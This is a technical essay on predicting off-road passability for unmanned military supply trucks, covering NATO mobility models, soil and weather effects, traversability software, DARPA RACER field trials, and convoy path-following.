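Nobody can test every metre of a route by hand, so in the 1960s and 1970s the US Army built computer models to predict movement across whole areas. This work led to the NATO Reference Mobility Model in 1978, with a second edition in 1992. The model's inputs are the vehicle's characteristics and maps of soil, slope, vegetation, roads and obstacles, adjusted for season and weather. It divides the map into patches of roughly uniform ground. For each patch, it works out whether the vehicle can cross, then how fast it can go, given the soil, slope and obstacles, how far the driver can see and how much shaking the driver can stand. Planners get one map of "go" and "no-go" ground and another of speeds.

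Whether a patch of ground is no-go depends on the vehicle as well as the terrain. Gorsich (2022), in *Next Generation NATO Reference Mobility Model (NG-NRMM)*, showed an area where 22% of the ground was no-go for the current Bradley, a tracked infantry fighting vehicle, and 6% was no-go for a Bradley with better running gear. A map made for tracked vehicles therefore can't be relied on for trucks, and a map made for empty trucks may be wrong for loaded ones.

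Two of the speed limits in the old model also depend on having a driver. One is usually the speed at which the driver's body absorbs 6 watts of vibration. Without a driver, that limit depends on how much vibration the sensors, computers and ammunition can withstand, so it might be higher or lower. The other limit depends on how far the driver can see. Unmanned trucks instead have what NATO calls a look-ahead speed limit, which combines the range of the sensors with delays in the network, the computer and the controls. An old speed map could therefore be wrong for unmanned trucks even if every soil reading in it were right.

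The successor, published in July 2021, is a standard that any company's software can meet. It replaces the old model's cone-index rules with a simulation of the vehicle's moving parts and the soil under each wheel or track. The terrain data include soil type, density, moisture and temperature in two layers, as well as roughness and land use. Each value is tagged as measured, inferred, taken from older records or made up as a placeholder. An officer would do well to check the tags, because a patch marked green may be based on a placeholder.

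### From yes or no to a probability

The newer maps can also show how likely the vehicle is to get across. The software picks random values for slope and soil strength from their likely ranges, runs the vehicle model, and repeats this many times. The estimated probability of "go" is the share of runs in which the vehicle crosses. According to NATO, reliability above 90% takes 10,000 or more runs for each point on the map, so developers usually fit a faster approximate model to a smaller number of full simulations.

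Suppose the true strength of the road rated 45 follows a bell curve around that figure, with a standard deviation of 9. One truck that needs a strength of 30 then has about a 95% chance of crossing. Five trucks that need 46 have slightly less than an even chance, and a column that needs 68 has less than a 1% chance. A yes-or-no map would show "go" for the single truck and "no-go" for the other two, even though the five trucks might well cross and the column would almost certainly fail.

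A spread of that size is plausible. *Safety Monitor for Off-Road Planning with Uncertainty Bounded Bekker Costs* (2025) notes that soil strength and moisture can vary within a few metres and that a moving vehicle cannot directly measure the properties that determine how soil responds. The paper sets bounds 20% above and below its soil values. Those values are constants in the sinkage and traction formulas, not cone indexes, so the 20% margin is only a rough guide to how much cone index varies.

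A truck's chance of completing a route can be much lower than its chance of crossing any one patch of ground. If the route crosses ten patches, each with a 95% chance of success, and the errors in those estimates are unrelated, the truck has only about a 60% chance of crossing all ten. If one error affects every patch, such as a wrong rain forecast for the whole area, the chance stays near 95%. Real roads lie in between. A map coloured patch by patch does not show how the errors are related, so a planner who reads 95% off it may be far too hopeful about a long route.

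### How well the models have done in trials

In September 2018, NATO researchers and software companies tested both generations of model against a light four-wheel-drive prototype at Houghton, Michigan. Gorsich reports that the old model predicted too high a speed on every stretch, by 75% on average. With that error, a 20 km trip planned for an hour would take an hour and three quarters. The new methods' predictions were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, with an average error of 6.2%. If errors in opposite directions cancelled out in that average, the typical error on a single stretch was larger.

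The improvement is probably real, though the people reporting it had a stake in the new standard. Paramsothy Jayakumar co-led the committee that wrote it, and he told DVIDS, the US military's news service, that the old model was "flawed and prone to give incorrect guidance". The trial used one vehicle at a site where researchers had measured the soil in detail. A transport unit driving a loaded ten-wheeled truck and relying on a map of a foreign country should expect larger errors.

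Speed is also easier to predict than whether a vehicle can cross at all. The 2021 standard lists no benchmark data for the tests that would show the weakest soil a vehicle can cross once or fifty times. It also has none for autonomous vehicles, which it leaves for later work. So the Michigan result supports the speed map much better than it supports the go/no-go map, which is the one an officer needs in mud.

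*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) reads the standard more generously, as a set of operating limits with a probability of crossing the terrain attached, including when sensors or controls work badly. That fairly describes what the NATO group wants, but an approval authority can't rely on this reading until someone tests driverless vehicles against the predictions. A second demonstration, planned for May 2022 at Trier in Germany, was to include the THeMIS, a small tracked vehicle that a person drives by remote control. It would have added useful data on light UGVs, but little on self-driving trucks.

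### What rain does, in numbers

Laboratory tests in the 1960s gave the Army a formula for each type of soil. For lean clay, a common fine-grained soil, it is

rating cone index = e^(15.506 − 3.530·ln m)

where m is the weight of water as a percentage of the weight of dry soil. The strength falls steeply as the clay gets wetter. If the moisture rises by a tenth, from 27.5% to about 30%, the clay loses more than a quarter of its strength.

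| Moisture by weight | Rating cone index | One truck (needs 30) | Five trucks (need about 46) | Fifty trucks (need 68) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73 | Go | Go | Go |
| 26% | 55 | Go | Go | No-go |
| 27.5% | 45 | Go | Doubtful | No-go |
| 29% | 37 | Go | No-go | No-go |
| 31% | 29 | No-go | No-go | No-go |

A road that can carry fifty trucks can carry none if its moisture rises by just seven percentage points. Lowering the rating from 45 to 30 takes about 7 mm of rain if all of it soaks in and stays in the top 15 cm. In practice, some water runs off or drains deeper, so it would take a heavier but still ordinary shower.

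Field readings seldom follow such smooth curves. In one set of 36 samples of lean clay and silt, moisture accounted for only about half the variation in a related measure of strength. The table is useful for judging whether the road is getting stronger or weaker, and roughly how fast, but it does not replace readings from a cone penetrometer.

Clean sand holds together better when damp than when dry. In the Army's formula, its cone index rises from about 200 at 5% moisture to 350 at 10%. A light rain can therefore improve a sandy track while ruining the clay track beside it. Any rule for cancelling runs above a certain rainfall needs to account for the soil.

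Rain can also stop a truck without weakening the soil underneath. In Army tests, more than 6 mm of rain within 15 minutes cut off-road traction by over half, while cone readings hardly changed. The water had saturated a thin surface layer and made it slick. Suppose a truck's wheels can push with a force equal to 35% of its weight, and the soil resists its motion with a force equal to 15%. The remaining 20% is roughly the steepest slope the truck can climb. If rain halves the traction to 17.5%, only 2.5% remains, so the truck can still move slowly on flat ground but can't climb a slope steeper than about 2.5%.

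One Army method classes fine-grained soil as slippery when the top centimetre has a rating of 50 or less, so the timing of the rain matters as well as the amount. Seven millimetres spread over a night may soften the road, whereas the same amount in 15 minutes may leave it firm but slippery. After such a downpour, waiting an hour or two for the surface to drain might be enough.

### Frost and thaw

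Freezing can turn an impassable road into a good one overnight, but it also makes cone readings useless. On ground with 12 cm of frost, a high reading mostly shows how hard it is to push a rod into frozen soil by hand, not how much weight the frozen crust can bear. A thin crust over wet clay may carry a pickup but break under a loaded truck.

Frozen ground thaws from the surface down. Meltwater cannot drain through the frozen layer below, so it collects in the thawed soil, which can be soaked even after days without rain. Wheels may sink through a thawed layer only a few centimetres deep and roll on the frozen ground beneath, but they bog down when the layer is deeper. For this reason, the Army's FASST model, which estimates soil strength from weather data, tracks the depth and wetness of the thawed layer. It also classifies the surface as dry, wet, snow-covered or icy. *Relationship Between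 Seasonal Vehicle Performance and Terrain Properties for Prepared Soils* (Frankenstein, Wheeler and Elder, 2025) covers three years of laboratory and field work on fine-grained soil and peat.

The daily cycle of freezing and thawing, which Ukrainian robot operators know from their own black soil, can reverse the usual advice to wait for fog to clear. If the five trucks had to leave on a foggy March morning, with the road frozen at seven and thawed by noon, waiting would put them on the worst surface of the day. Leaving early at low speed, with a soldier in the lead truck, could be the better choice.

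### How much forecasts and satellites can tell

A forecast of soil strength starts with a weather model, which predicts rain, temperature and wind. A water-balance model then adds the rain to the water already in the soil and subtracts what runs off, evaporates or drains away. Finally, a formula for the soil type shown on a soil map, like the one for lean clay, converts moisture into strength. An error at any step carries into the next, and the last step magnifies it because a small change in moisture makes a large change in strength.

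Satellites can correct the starting value, but their moisture readings, like the estimates from large-scale models, typically cover squares 5 to 40 km on a side, so one number may represent a dry ridge, a wet valley and the road that crosses both. NATO includes a method that sharpens the resolution to less than 100 m. It works out where water would go by estimating how much rain soaks in and how much water drains to deeper soil, flows downhill, or is lost to the air through evaporation and plants. It needs little more than an elevation map and vegetation data, and can cover an area 150 km square in three or four minutes.

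The pattern it produces makes physical sense, and older Army surveys also found that vehicles were more likely to get through on high ground than on low ground. But the method takes its fine detail from the shape of the land, not from new measurements, so it would miss a blocked culvert that floods 50 m of road. When the standard came out, its developers were still estimating its error.

Satellite readings can show that a district is wetter than last week, but they are not accurate enough to show how many trucks a particular road will carry. NASA designed SMAP, its soil-moisture satellite, to be accurate to about 4 percentage points by volume in the top 5 cm of soil. In lean clay, that is about 3 points by weight. For a road with a true rating of 45, an error of that size in either direction would give an estimate anywhere from 32 to 67, which is nearly the whole range between carrying one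 truck and carrying fifty.

Elevation maps have a similar problem. For most of the world, their data points are about 30 or 90 m apart, so they miss a ditch or a collapsed road edge. The 2021 standard suggests 10 m data for planning by a brigade or battalion and 1 m data, backed by direct measurement, for a company choosing its route. A unit of about company size would send the five trucks, but 1 m data are rare in the field.

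The standard includes a survey of more than 60 operational planners from NATO countries, about 30% of whom used a predictive tool to choose routes. All of them said they finished their terrain analysis well before an operation, and they acknowledged that not accounting for current conditions was a weakness. Asked to rate possible outputs from one to five, they gave 4.6 to a go/no-go answer for several vehicles and 4.1 to one for a single vehicle. That preference makes sense because ground that can carry one pass may not carry fifty.

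About half of the planners took readings with a cone or a similar tool, and the others sent a vehicle ahead and looked at its ruts and wheel slip. Unmanned trucks suit the second approach well because they can compare their wheel speed with their true speed all along the route and send the slip readings back before the next truck leaves. Readings taken on the day, from the same type of truck with the same load, seem more useful than any satellite estimate. If the ground is too soft, one truck gets stuck, possibly in the middle of a one-lane road. A small robot would be a smaller loss, but it presses on the soil so much less that its success is weak evidence that a ten-wheeler could get through.

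### Snow and ice

Snow resists a vehicle in much the same way as soft soil. On the Greenland ice cap in 1955 and 1957, Army researchers compared vehicle performance with ten measures of snow strength and two physical properties of snow, and cone index matched performance best. Depth alone is therefore a poor limit. Wheels may pack 40 cm of light powder into a firm track, but 40 cm of wet, settled snow can stop them. The danger rises sharply once packed snow reaches the underside of the truck, because the snow then carries part of the weight and the tyres lose grip. Snow also insulates the ground, so an early fall on unfrozen mud can keep the mud from freezing for weeks.

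For frozen lakes and rivers, a common rule of thumb for clear, solid freshwater ice is

thickness in inches = 4 × √(weight in short tons)

By this rule, a 20-tonne truck needs about 48 cm of ice and a 40-tonne truck about 67 cm. White ice, which contains air, is weaker, and engineers often count it at half its thickness. The rule also assumes that the truck keeps moving. Ice keeps sagging under a parked truck and may eventually crack, so stopping halfway across as a precaution, which would be sensible on a road, could sink the truck. Software that drives over ice needs a different instruction, such as to continue slowly to the far bank if it can.

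### Side slopes and overturning

A truck standing on a side slope tips over when its centre of gravity moves outside its downhill wheels. For a rigid truck, this happens at a slope of

T / (2h)

where T is the distance between the left and right wheels and h is the height of the centre of gravity. With wheels 2 m apart and a centre of gravity 1.8 m up, the limit is about 56%, or 29 degrees. Real trucks tip sooner, because the springs and tyres give way on the low side and the load may shift.

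Turning reduces that margin. When a truck on a side slope steers uphill, its momentum pushes it toward the downhill side, which effectively adds v²/(gR) to the slope, where R is the radius of the turn. On a 20% slope, a turn with a 30 m radius at 30 km/h brings the total to about 44%. At 40 km/h the total is 62%, and the truck rolls. Soft ground reduces the margin further. If the downhill wheels sink 20 cm deeper than the uphill ones, the tilt grows by 10 percentage points.

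A NATO test measures the highest speed at which a vehicle can swerve round an obstacle on a side slope. The driver crosses the slope, swerves downhill round an obstacle 3 m wide and returns to the original line, all within 30 m. The slope is 30% on a hard surface and 20% on soft ground. These figures give a sense of where engineers expect trouble, but they are not safe limits for every truck. Obstacle-avoidance software makes the same manoeuvre when it finds a rock in its path, but on a side slope braking may be safer.

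Ice lowers the limit much further, because the truck slides before it tips. With a friction coefficient of 0.1, the truck starts to slip sideways on a 10% slope. If its wheels then hit a soft edge or a kerb of frozen mud, it can still overturn.

Maps are poor at showing whether the ground will carry a vehicle. *Occlusion-Aware, Quasi-Static, Stability-Oriented Trajectory Planning on Uneven Terrain* (2026) criticises planning methods that give a patch of ground one level of risk regardless of where a vehicle's four wheels land on it. A truck straddling a rut may stay almost level, but half a metre to the left it may have two wheels in the rut.

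### Flooded crossings

Moving water lifts a vehicle and pushes it sideways at the same time. The truck stays put only while its grip exceeds the push:

μ(W − B) > ½·ρ·C·A·v²

W is the truck's weight, B the upward force of the water, μ the coefficient of friction with the stream bed, ρ the density of water, C a drag factor close to 1, A the area of the truck's side under water, and v the speed of the current. Because the speed is squared, a current twice as fast pushes four times as hard.

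A loaded 20-tonne truck with 5 m² of its side under water, 5 tonnes of lift, a friction coefficient of 0.3 and a drag coefficient of 1.1 would begin to slide when the current reached about 4 m/s. This is a simplified case, since water can also wash away the stream bed, hide a hole or drown the engine before the truck slides. Sliding depends on the current as well as the depth, so a depth limit for still water can be dangerously high for a flood. The 2021 standard lists fording depth among the things that future models should predict, but has no test data for it yet.

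A crossing can also change faster than maps are updated. Rain far upstream may raise a creek even where the sky is clear. In 2016, nine people in an Army truck died at a flooded crossing at Fort Hood, Texas. A gauge reading taken at the ford just before the trucks arrive is more useful than the morning's forecast.

The return trip may be more dangerous than the trip out. If the truck has delivered its load and now weighs 10 tonnes, the same water lifts half its weight, and the truck starts to slide in a current of 2.3 m/s instead of 4 m/s. A truck that crossed safely with its load at eight may have to wait on the far bank at ten, even if the creek has not risen and the current is still 3 m/s.

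## How does a vehicle judge the ground ahead, and how often is it wrong?

A planner's map of soil strength covers whole stretches of road. Once a truck is moving, a person or software has to judge the ground at a much finer scale and decide whether to drive over each patch, slow down or steer round it. In waypoint navigation, the software does this alone. It estimates traversability, which is how safely and easily a given vehicle can cross a given patch of ground.

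### From laser points to a steering command

The software must first work out how the vehicle has moved since the last scan, or successive scans will not line up. *AlphaTruck* (Rana, Thorpe and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process on a one-fifth-scale test truck that drives itself over rocks, roots and ruts at 6 to 10 metres per second (22 to 36 km/h). The truck's computer combines lidar scans with motion sensor readings to estimate position and tilt about 200 times a second. It does not count wheel turns, because wheel slip makes them misleading.

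The software then adds the scans to a map centred on the vehicle. *Learning-on-the-Drive* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2023) used a map 120 m on a side with 25 cm cells. The lowest points around each cell give the ground height, and the highest point gives the height of any object. Differences in ground height between neighbouring cells give the slope. The software also calculates planarity, or how closely the points lie to a flat sheet, which helps to distinguish a smooth trail from grass. Many systems add a camera, whose software labels parts of the image as dirt, grass or rock and places those labels on the map.

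Each cell then gets a cost. Chen and colleagues used a simple rule:

cost = 10, if an object is at least 1 m tall

cost = 6 − planarity + slope, otherwise (between 0 and 6)

A smooth, level trail gets a low penalty, while grass and steep slopes get higher ones. Below the 1 m threshold, height doesn't affect the penalty, so a 90 cm boulder can get a penalty no higher than a rough slope's. A planner would avoid the boulder if ground with a lower penalty lay beside it, but the rule doesn't forbid driving into it. Engineers have to choose such thresholds for each type of vehicle, and a value that suits a light all-terrain vehicle may be wrong for a loaded ten-wheeler.

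The AlphaTruck's planner chooses a path by generating 600 possible sequences of steering and throttle commands. It predicts where each would take the vehicle over the next two seconds and adds up the penalties along the way. It then builds a command mostly from the sequences with the lowest totals, carries out the first part and starts again, 30 to 50 times a second. At 10 metres per second, the two-second plan covers only 20 metres.

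The last step is to compare the vehicle's actual motion with the motion its wheels should have produced. Samson, Baril and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Motion Distortion Between Vehicle Field Deployments*, measure the difference as

slip velocity = velocity expected without slip − measured velocity

If the wheels turn fast enough to drive the truck at 5 metres per second but it moves at only 4, the slip velocity is 1 metre per second. The AlphaTruck can use its recent motion to adjust its model of the vehicle while driving, so that on mud the planner allows for wider turns and longer stopping distances, but this adjustment begins only once the wheels are on the mud.

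### Shape, appearance and ride

The oldest way to judge a patch of ground uses geometric rules, without learning. In Majhor and Bos (2025), *Performance Characterization of a Point-Cloud-Based Path Planner in Off-Road Terrain*, the software fits a plane to the laser points in a patch the size of the robot. It rejects the patch if the robot would tilt more than 30 degrees sideways, pitch too steeply, or meet too high a step. In 30,000 simulated runs over three rough landscapes, a small wheeled robot reached its goal 98% of the time. It also succeeded in all 30 field runs, but that is too few to rule out a failure rate of several percent.

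The conditions were favourable. A person had first driven the robot around the field site by remote control to map it, and satellite positioning was accurate to about a centimetre. The simulated goals were only 35 m away. If every 35 m of a route carried the same independent 2% risk, the robot would have about a 56% chance of completing a kilometre. An ordinary dirt road is easier than those landscapes, but a supply run is much longer than a kilometre.

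Geometric rules describe whatever surface reflected the laser. Over tall grass, that surface may be the tops of the blades, so a ditch underneath does not appear on the map. A crust of snow looks smooth and level whether or not it will hold a truck.

Image classification can tell a vehicle whether the ground ahead is water or dirt, but not how deep the water is. The categories are also coarse. Cai, Everett and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Aware Off-Road Navigation via a Learned Speed Distribution Map*, point out that two widely used sets of labelled off-road images have 20 and 24 categories, but only broad ones for bushes, grass and trees. A truck can flatten some bushes, while others will stop it. Samson and colleagues describe a worse case in winter driving, when a thin layer of snow hides more slippery ice. Lighting causes errors too. Rana and colleagues had to reduce contrast when direct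 sun entered the lens and increase it under cloud.

A vehicle can also learn from its own driving by recording vibration, slip or the speed it achieved, and linking them to what its sensors registered just before. The results apply to that vehicle with that load, unlike those from a general set of labelled images. But the vehicle has to drive on bad ground to learn that it is bad. The group behind the Samson paper completed 18.8 km of autonomous driving in a subarctic forest in winter, but found that a robot turning too sharply in deep snow could sink until people had to dig it out. In another of the group's tests, on wet snow, a battery drained unexpectedly.

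| Method | Water of unknown depth | Grass over a ditch | Crusted snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric rules | A flat surface, or a gap in the map | The grass tops may pass for ground | Looks like firm, level ground |
| Image classification | Identifies water but not its depth | Identifies grass but not the ditch | Identifies snow but not its strength |
| Learning from the ride | Depth becomes clear once the truck is in it | The ditch becomes clear when a wheel drops | Strength becomes clear when the crust holds or breaks |

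Combining lidar with a camera mainly helps a vehicle judge terrain farther ahead. Chen and colleagues estimate that lidar is useful for this out to about 30 m, and a camera to more than 50 m. Their vehicle photographs distant ground, measures it with lidar when it gets closer, and uses the measurement to label the earlier photograph, so the camera software keeps learning during the drive. After 45 seconds, the software's estimates were on average 43% better than those from lidar alone and 164% better than those from a camera system that could not adapt.

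Those figures come from four 75-second recordings, made with an all-terrain vehicle in Pennsylvania woods and on dry Californian hills. They measure the quality of the estimates, not whether the vehicle would have driven better. The labels are also based on shape alone, so a flat sheet of mud is rated as easy to cross as a flat, firm trail, and the camera system trained on them repeats that mistake at a greater distance.

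### Planning for the bad outcome

Since the software can't be sure what lies under the grass, it can treat the cost of a patch as a range of possible outcomes. Suppose a muddy dip lies ahead. With 95% probability the truck crosses it in 1 minute, and with 5% probability it bogs down and needs 20 minutes to back out and go round. The average is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 minutes

If a dry detour always takes 3 minutes, a planner that minimises the average will choose the dip.

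A risk-aware planner also considers the bad outcomes separately. Its usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes, where the user decides what share counts as "worst". For the dip, half of the worst tenth of outcomes take 20 minutes and the other half take 1, so

CVaR = (0.05 × 20 + 0.05 × 1) / 0.10 = 10.5 minutes

By this measure the detour is much better. The planner can also mix the two measures:

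score = β × CVaR + (1 − β) × average

β sets how much weight the bad tail gets, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. In this example, the detour becomes the better choice once β exceeds about 0.12. An operator can raise β for a truck full of ammunition and lower it for an empty one without retraining anything.

Cai and colleagues applied this idea to speed. Their software learns a "speed distribution map", which gives the likelihood of each actual speed for a given type of ground and commanded speed. For vegetation, the distribution had two peaks, one near the commanded speed and one near zero, because the robot either pushed through or hit something solid. An average speed would have described neither case. Here the worst outcomes are the lowest speeds, so CVaR is the average of the slowest tenth of the speeds in the distribution.

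The planner was tested in simulation on trips of up to 35 m, with a 40-second limit. About a quarter of the bushes were solid, and the software could not distinguish them from soft grass. Raising β from 0 to 0.6 increased the success rate from 42% to 72% and slowed the robot moderately, but more than a quarter of the runs still failed. Above about 0.8, the robot became too cautious. It had trained in another area of the same simulated world, so its learned distribution roughly matched how often a bush would stop it. In a new valley with more stumps in the grass, that distribution would underestimate how often vegetation would stop the robot.

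By default, Cai and colleagues' map gives unknown ground a speed of zero, which they consider sensible where the ground might be water. On a dirt road after rain, that setting could stop a truck at every large puddle. A higher speed would keep the truck moving but would sometimes send it into a deep hole.

Adding up the scores for single patches can overstate the risk of a route. For ten dips like the one above, the CVaRs add up to 105 minutes. If the dips are independent, the worst tenth of whole trips takes only about 48 minutes, because a truck seldom bogs down in many of them. The 105-minute figure is right only if a single cause, such as more rain than expected, makes the truck bog down in all ten or none. A planner that adds patch scores may therefore send trucks on long, unnecessary detours.

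### What happened when the vehicles drove

The largest off-road tests were part of RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency), a programme started in 2021 by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. DARPA gave competing research teams identical all-terrain vehicles so that only their software differed. In March 2023 the teams tested them in the Mojave Desert with nobody aboard and a safety operator following in another vehicle. According to DARPA's *RACER’s off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023), they drove 246 miles (396 km) in more than 55 runs, among rocks, bushes and ditches that could disable a vehicle. The top speed was about 40 km/h, but the total driving time of 24.6 hours works out to an average of only 16 km/h.

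Late that year, two teams ran their vehicles in Texas on ground they had never seen, without practice runs. DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) reports more than 150 miles (240 km) in over 30 runs, at up to 48 km/h, through trees, slopes and creek crossings. Night runs went as well as day runs. This is better evidence for a supply convoy than the desert test, because the vegetation was denser and the software had not been used there before. But DARPA gave no count of human interventions for either event, although reducing them was one of the programme's goals. It also reported no results for rain, fog or snow.

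About half a year later, the US Army held its own assessment of commercial software in Texas, at what was then Fort Cavazos. This test prompted Major General Dean's remark that industry lagged far behind expectations off-road. Defense News' *US Army aims to pick a robotic combat vehicle vendor next spring* (2024) gives his reasons. One robot had to descend a hill by switchbacks and cross a creek at the bottom, but it could not manage the switchbacks. The sensors also had trouble with negative obstacles, meaning holes and drops, because a dip ahead could be a puddle or a cliff. Dean said people had to intervene too often, though he still preferred this to driving the robot remotely all the time. That November he called the technology "not that great" (Minadeo, 2024, *Army Robotic Combat Vehicle faces a challenge on two fronts*).

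Dean's account and DARPA's can both be accurate, because a vehicle can cover hundreds of kilometres with regular help and still fail at one hairpin bend. The tests also used different courses and had no common measure of failure. Overland AI, which grew out of research by one of the RACER teams, was one of the three companies working with the Army at the time, but Defense News does not identify whose robot failed.

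*Frustrations mount over Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle autonomy, acquisition approach* (Breaking Defense, 2024) had reported a different complaint from several companies that summer, that the Army was relying on its own immature software when better commercial products might exist. The Saudi convoy partly supports this complaint. The Army's software mistook speed bumps and bridges for obstacles, and the trucks stopped or dropped out of robotic mode, even though they were on highways with a safety operator at the wheel of every truck. But this does not answer Dean, who had found commercial software inadequate.

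DARPA held the last numbered RACER experiment in the autumn of 2025, and *RACER's finish line* (DARPA, 2026) reports that vehicles crossed complex terrain without human intervention. Soldiers at the National Training Center in California then used them for long-range scouting in a mock battle. In the spring of 2026, four of Overland AI's vehicles spent a month with an Army brigade in Louisiana, where the company reports an 8 km supply run and a 12 km command post move (Overland AI, 2026). A second Overland AI announcement (2026) describes a Marine Corps prototype that drove over mixed terrain for several hours without intervention.

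By June, the company's chief executive, Byron Boots, was telling reporters that "tech maturity is really there", and the Marines had ordered about a dozen vehicles, according to Military Times' *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles* (2026). A manager at the Army's research laboratory said its vehicles could now get through dense vegetation at operational speeds, according to the U.S. Army's *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy*. DARPA has also run four vehicles as a team in an exercise at Fort Knox, Kentucky. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* quotes a DARPA adviser as saying that they drive off-road at least as fast as a human could.

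The technology has clearly improved since Dean's test, but it is hard to tell by how much because none of these reports gives a failure rate. An officer needs to know the average distance between interventions. If interventions occur at random and one truck needs help every 10 km on average, it has about a 14% chance of finishing a 20 km run unaided. If it needs help every 100 km on average, the chance is about 82%. A few unaided hours at a demonstration do not show which of these rates is closer to the truth. Army Times reported that the Army planned for soldiers to evaluate self-driving squad vehicles from three companies in May 2026, but the Army does not appear to have published the results.

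Even a published count of interventions would need to define what counts as one. In *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026), where an all-terrain vehicle drove five courses of 250 to 400 m, an operator intervened if the vehicle was about to hit dangerous ground or had committed to a dead end. In *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026), a safety driver could only take over completely, which ended the trial. That vehicle also had a full map of the terrain and obstacles in advance, so the takeovers measure how well the software controls the vehicle rather than its ability to judge the ground.

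Controlling a vehicle on rough ground is difficult even with perfect information about the terrain. *Verti-Bench* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested ten driving systems on 1,000 simulated tasks each, and gave every system a perfect map of heights, surfaces and obstacles. A vehicle had to cover about 120 m of extremely rugged ground in under a minute. The best system succeeded 58% of the time and the worst 10%. On snow, mud and sand, the best success rate was about 40%. Depending on the system, vehicles got stuck in 25 to 76% of the tasks and rolled over in 14 to 19%.

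One of the ten was a simple controller that steered toward a point 10 metres ahead at a steady 3 metres per second and ignored the shape of the ground. It succeeded 49% of the time and beat seven of the other nine. A supply road is far gentler than these landscapes, and the one-minute limit penalised careful driving, so the percentages are a poor guide to how convoys would perform. The drop on soft ground matters more. Perfect sensors would not remove it, because the software already had the right map and still could not predict well enough how the vehicle would move over the ground. A small physical check with one-tenth-scale vehicles on rocks, foam and wood gave results in line with the simulation, but it did not include mud or snow.

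### Does the software know when it is wrong?

A risk-aware planner can choose the wrong route if its probabilities are wrong. If the software puts the chance of bogging down in the dip at 1% when it is really 5%, the worst tenth of outcomes appears to average 2.9 minutes. So even a planner with β at 1 would choose the dip over the three-minute detour.

A system is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. Of the patches it gives a 95% chance of being passable, about 95% should turn out to be passable. If only 80% are, a truck crossing ten of them has about an 11% chance of getting across them all instead of 60%, assuming the patches are independent. To check calibration, engineers need both the software's probabilities and a record of what happened on the patches it rated. *ProTrav* (October 2026) notes that recent learned systems generally produce a single traversability value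 with no measure of uncertainty. Its own method carries uncertainty about the height of the ground through to the final estimate. That should help with rocks and ditches, but on a muddy road the strength of the ground can be unknown even when its height is known precisely.

Calibration can also fail when conditions change. A system trained in summer may be right 95% of the time in summer and much less often during a thaw, while its stated confidence stays the same. There is little direct evidence on seasons. Chen and colleagues tested a change of place, from green woods to dry yellow hills, and the camera system that could not adapt did far worse than the one that could. Lee's fog experiment is a closer parallel because the detector's confidence looked normal even when it was wrong, although the experiment concerned cars, not terrain.

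Slip measurements can also be misleading on ice. Samson and colleagues drove a 470 kg robot on gravel and on an ice rink, and their measure of slip was 5% lower on the ice. They explain that the measure does not capture the long slides that follow a change of speed or direction. Software relying on this number alone would rate ice as slightly easier than gravel. In earlier work by the same group, even advanced learned models failed to accurately predict the robot's motion on ice. The group also warns that friction on one patch can change within a day.

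One remedy is to detect unfamiliar conditions and stop relying on what the system has learned. Chen and colleagues' software reduces each image to a list of numbers and measures how far the last ten images are from those it trained on. If the difference is too large, it ignores the camera and uses only lidar. It also does this if the camera's recent estimates have disagreed too much with the lidar, which protects against mud on the lens. Using only lidar cuts the range of reliable terrain data from 50 m or more to 30 m, so a truck on slick mud has to keep to about 43 km/h, even if it reacts in half a second.

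Such a check detects changes in the ground's appearance, so it can misjudge the ground's condition. Fresh snow on a firm road looks new and would trigger the fallback unnecessarily. A clay road that has thawed since morning has the same shape and may look almost the same, so neither the lidar nor the camera would raise an alarm.

RACER's software predicts terrain it cannot yet detect, such as the far side of a hill, and drives more cautiously as its uncertainty grows. DARPA's programme manager said teams could retrain it for a new environment in a day instead of weeks. That is fast enough for a move to another country, but too slow for a road that is frozen at 7 a.m. and soft by noon. A truck can adjust to slip within seconds, but only after it has driven onto the soft ground.

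Faults in the machine are easier to detect. Rana and colleagues found that hot weather slowed the AlphaTruck's computer enough to cause navigation failures, and once shut down its network router. They now monitor temperature, voltage and each sensor's data rate, which often reveals that an apparent error of judgement was a power or cooling problem. A truck could report the same readings before departure. It would need outside information to judge the thawing road, such as the ground temperature or the slip that another truck measured an hour earlier.

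## What changes when several vehicles travel together?

In a convoy, every truck but the first drives over ground that another truck has just crossed. The leader has already encountered any washout or fallen branch, so the followers need much less judgement of their own, but only while they stay on the leader's path. Unlike a lone truck, each follower also risks hitting the truck in front if it can't stop in time.

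### How a follower repeats the path

In most systems, the lead vehicle's computer records its positions as a trail of points, often called breadcrumbs, and radios them to the trucks behind. Hu and Tang (2020), in *Modeling and Development of Operation Guidelines for Leader-Follower Autonomous Truck-Mounted Attenuator Vehicles*, describe a version for road works in which a driverless truck with a crash cushion follows a maintenance truck. The equipment was originally built for the US military. Each breadcrumb holds the leader's position, heading and speed, so the follower can turn and slow down where the leader did.

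The method depends on accurate positions for both trucks. Jaczkowski (2003), in *Robotic Follower Experimentation Results*, warned that satellite positions could be wrong by up to 100 m, which in the worst case would put a follower 200 m from the leader's path. Two trucks close together usually have mostly the same error, so it largely cancels out. It may not cancel if the follower comes hours later, or if trees block some satellites from one truck.

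When a truck loses all satellite signals, it has to work out its position from its own motion, and the error grows with distance. A heading error of one degree puts it 1.7 m to the side after 100 m. If it measures distance by counting wheel turns, 10% slip over the same distance makes it start the next bend 10 m too early. Hu and Tang's test required the road-works truck to stay within 15 cm of its path for at least 45 seconds without satellites, and to begin an automatic stop within a minute. At the test speed of 12 km/h, the truck covers only about 150 m in 45 seconds.

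A follower can also track the vehicle ahead with a camera, lidar or radar, which requires neither satellites nor a radio link. But if it simply steers at that vehicle, it cuts corners. On a long bend of radius R, with a gap of g, it settles into a circle of radius

r = √(R² − g²)

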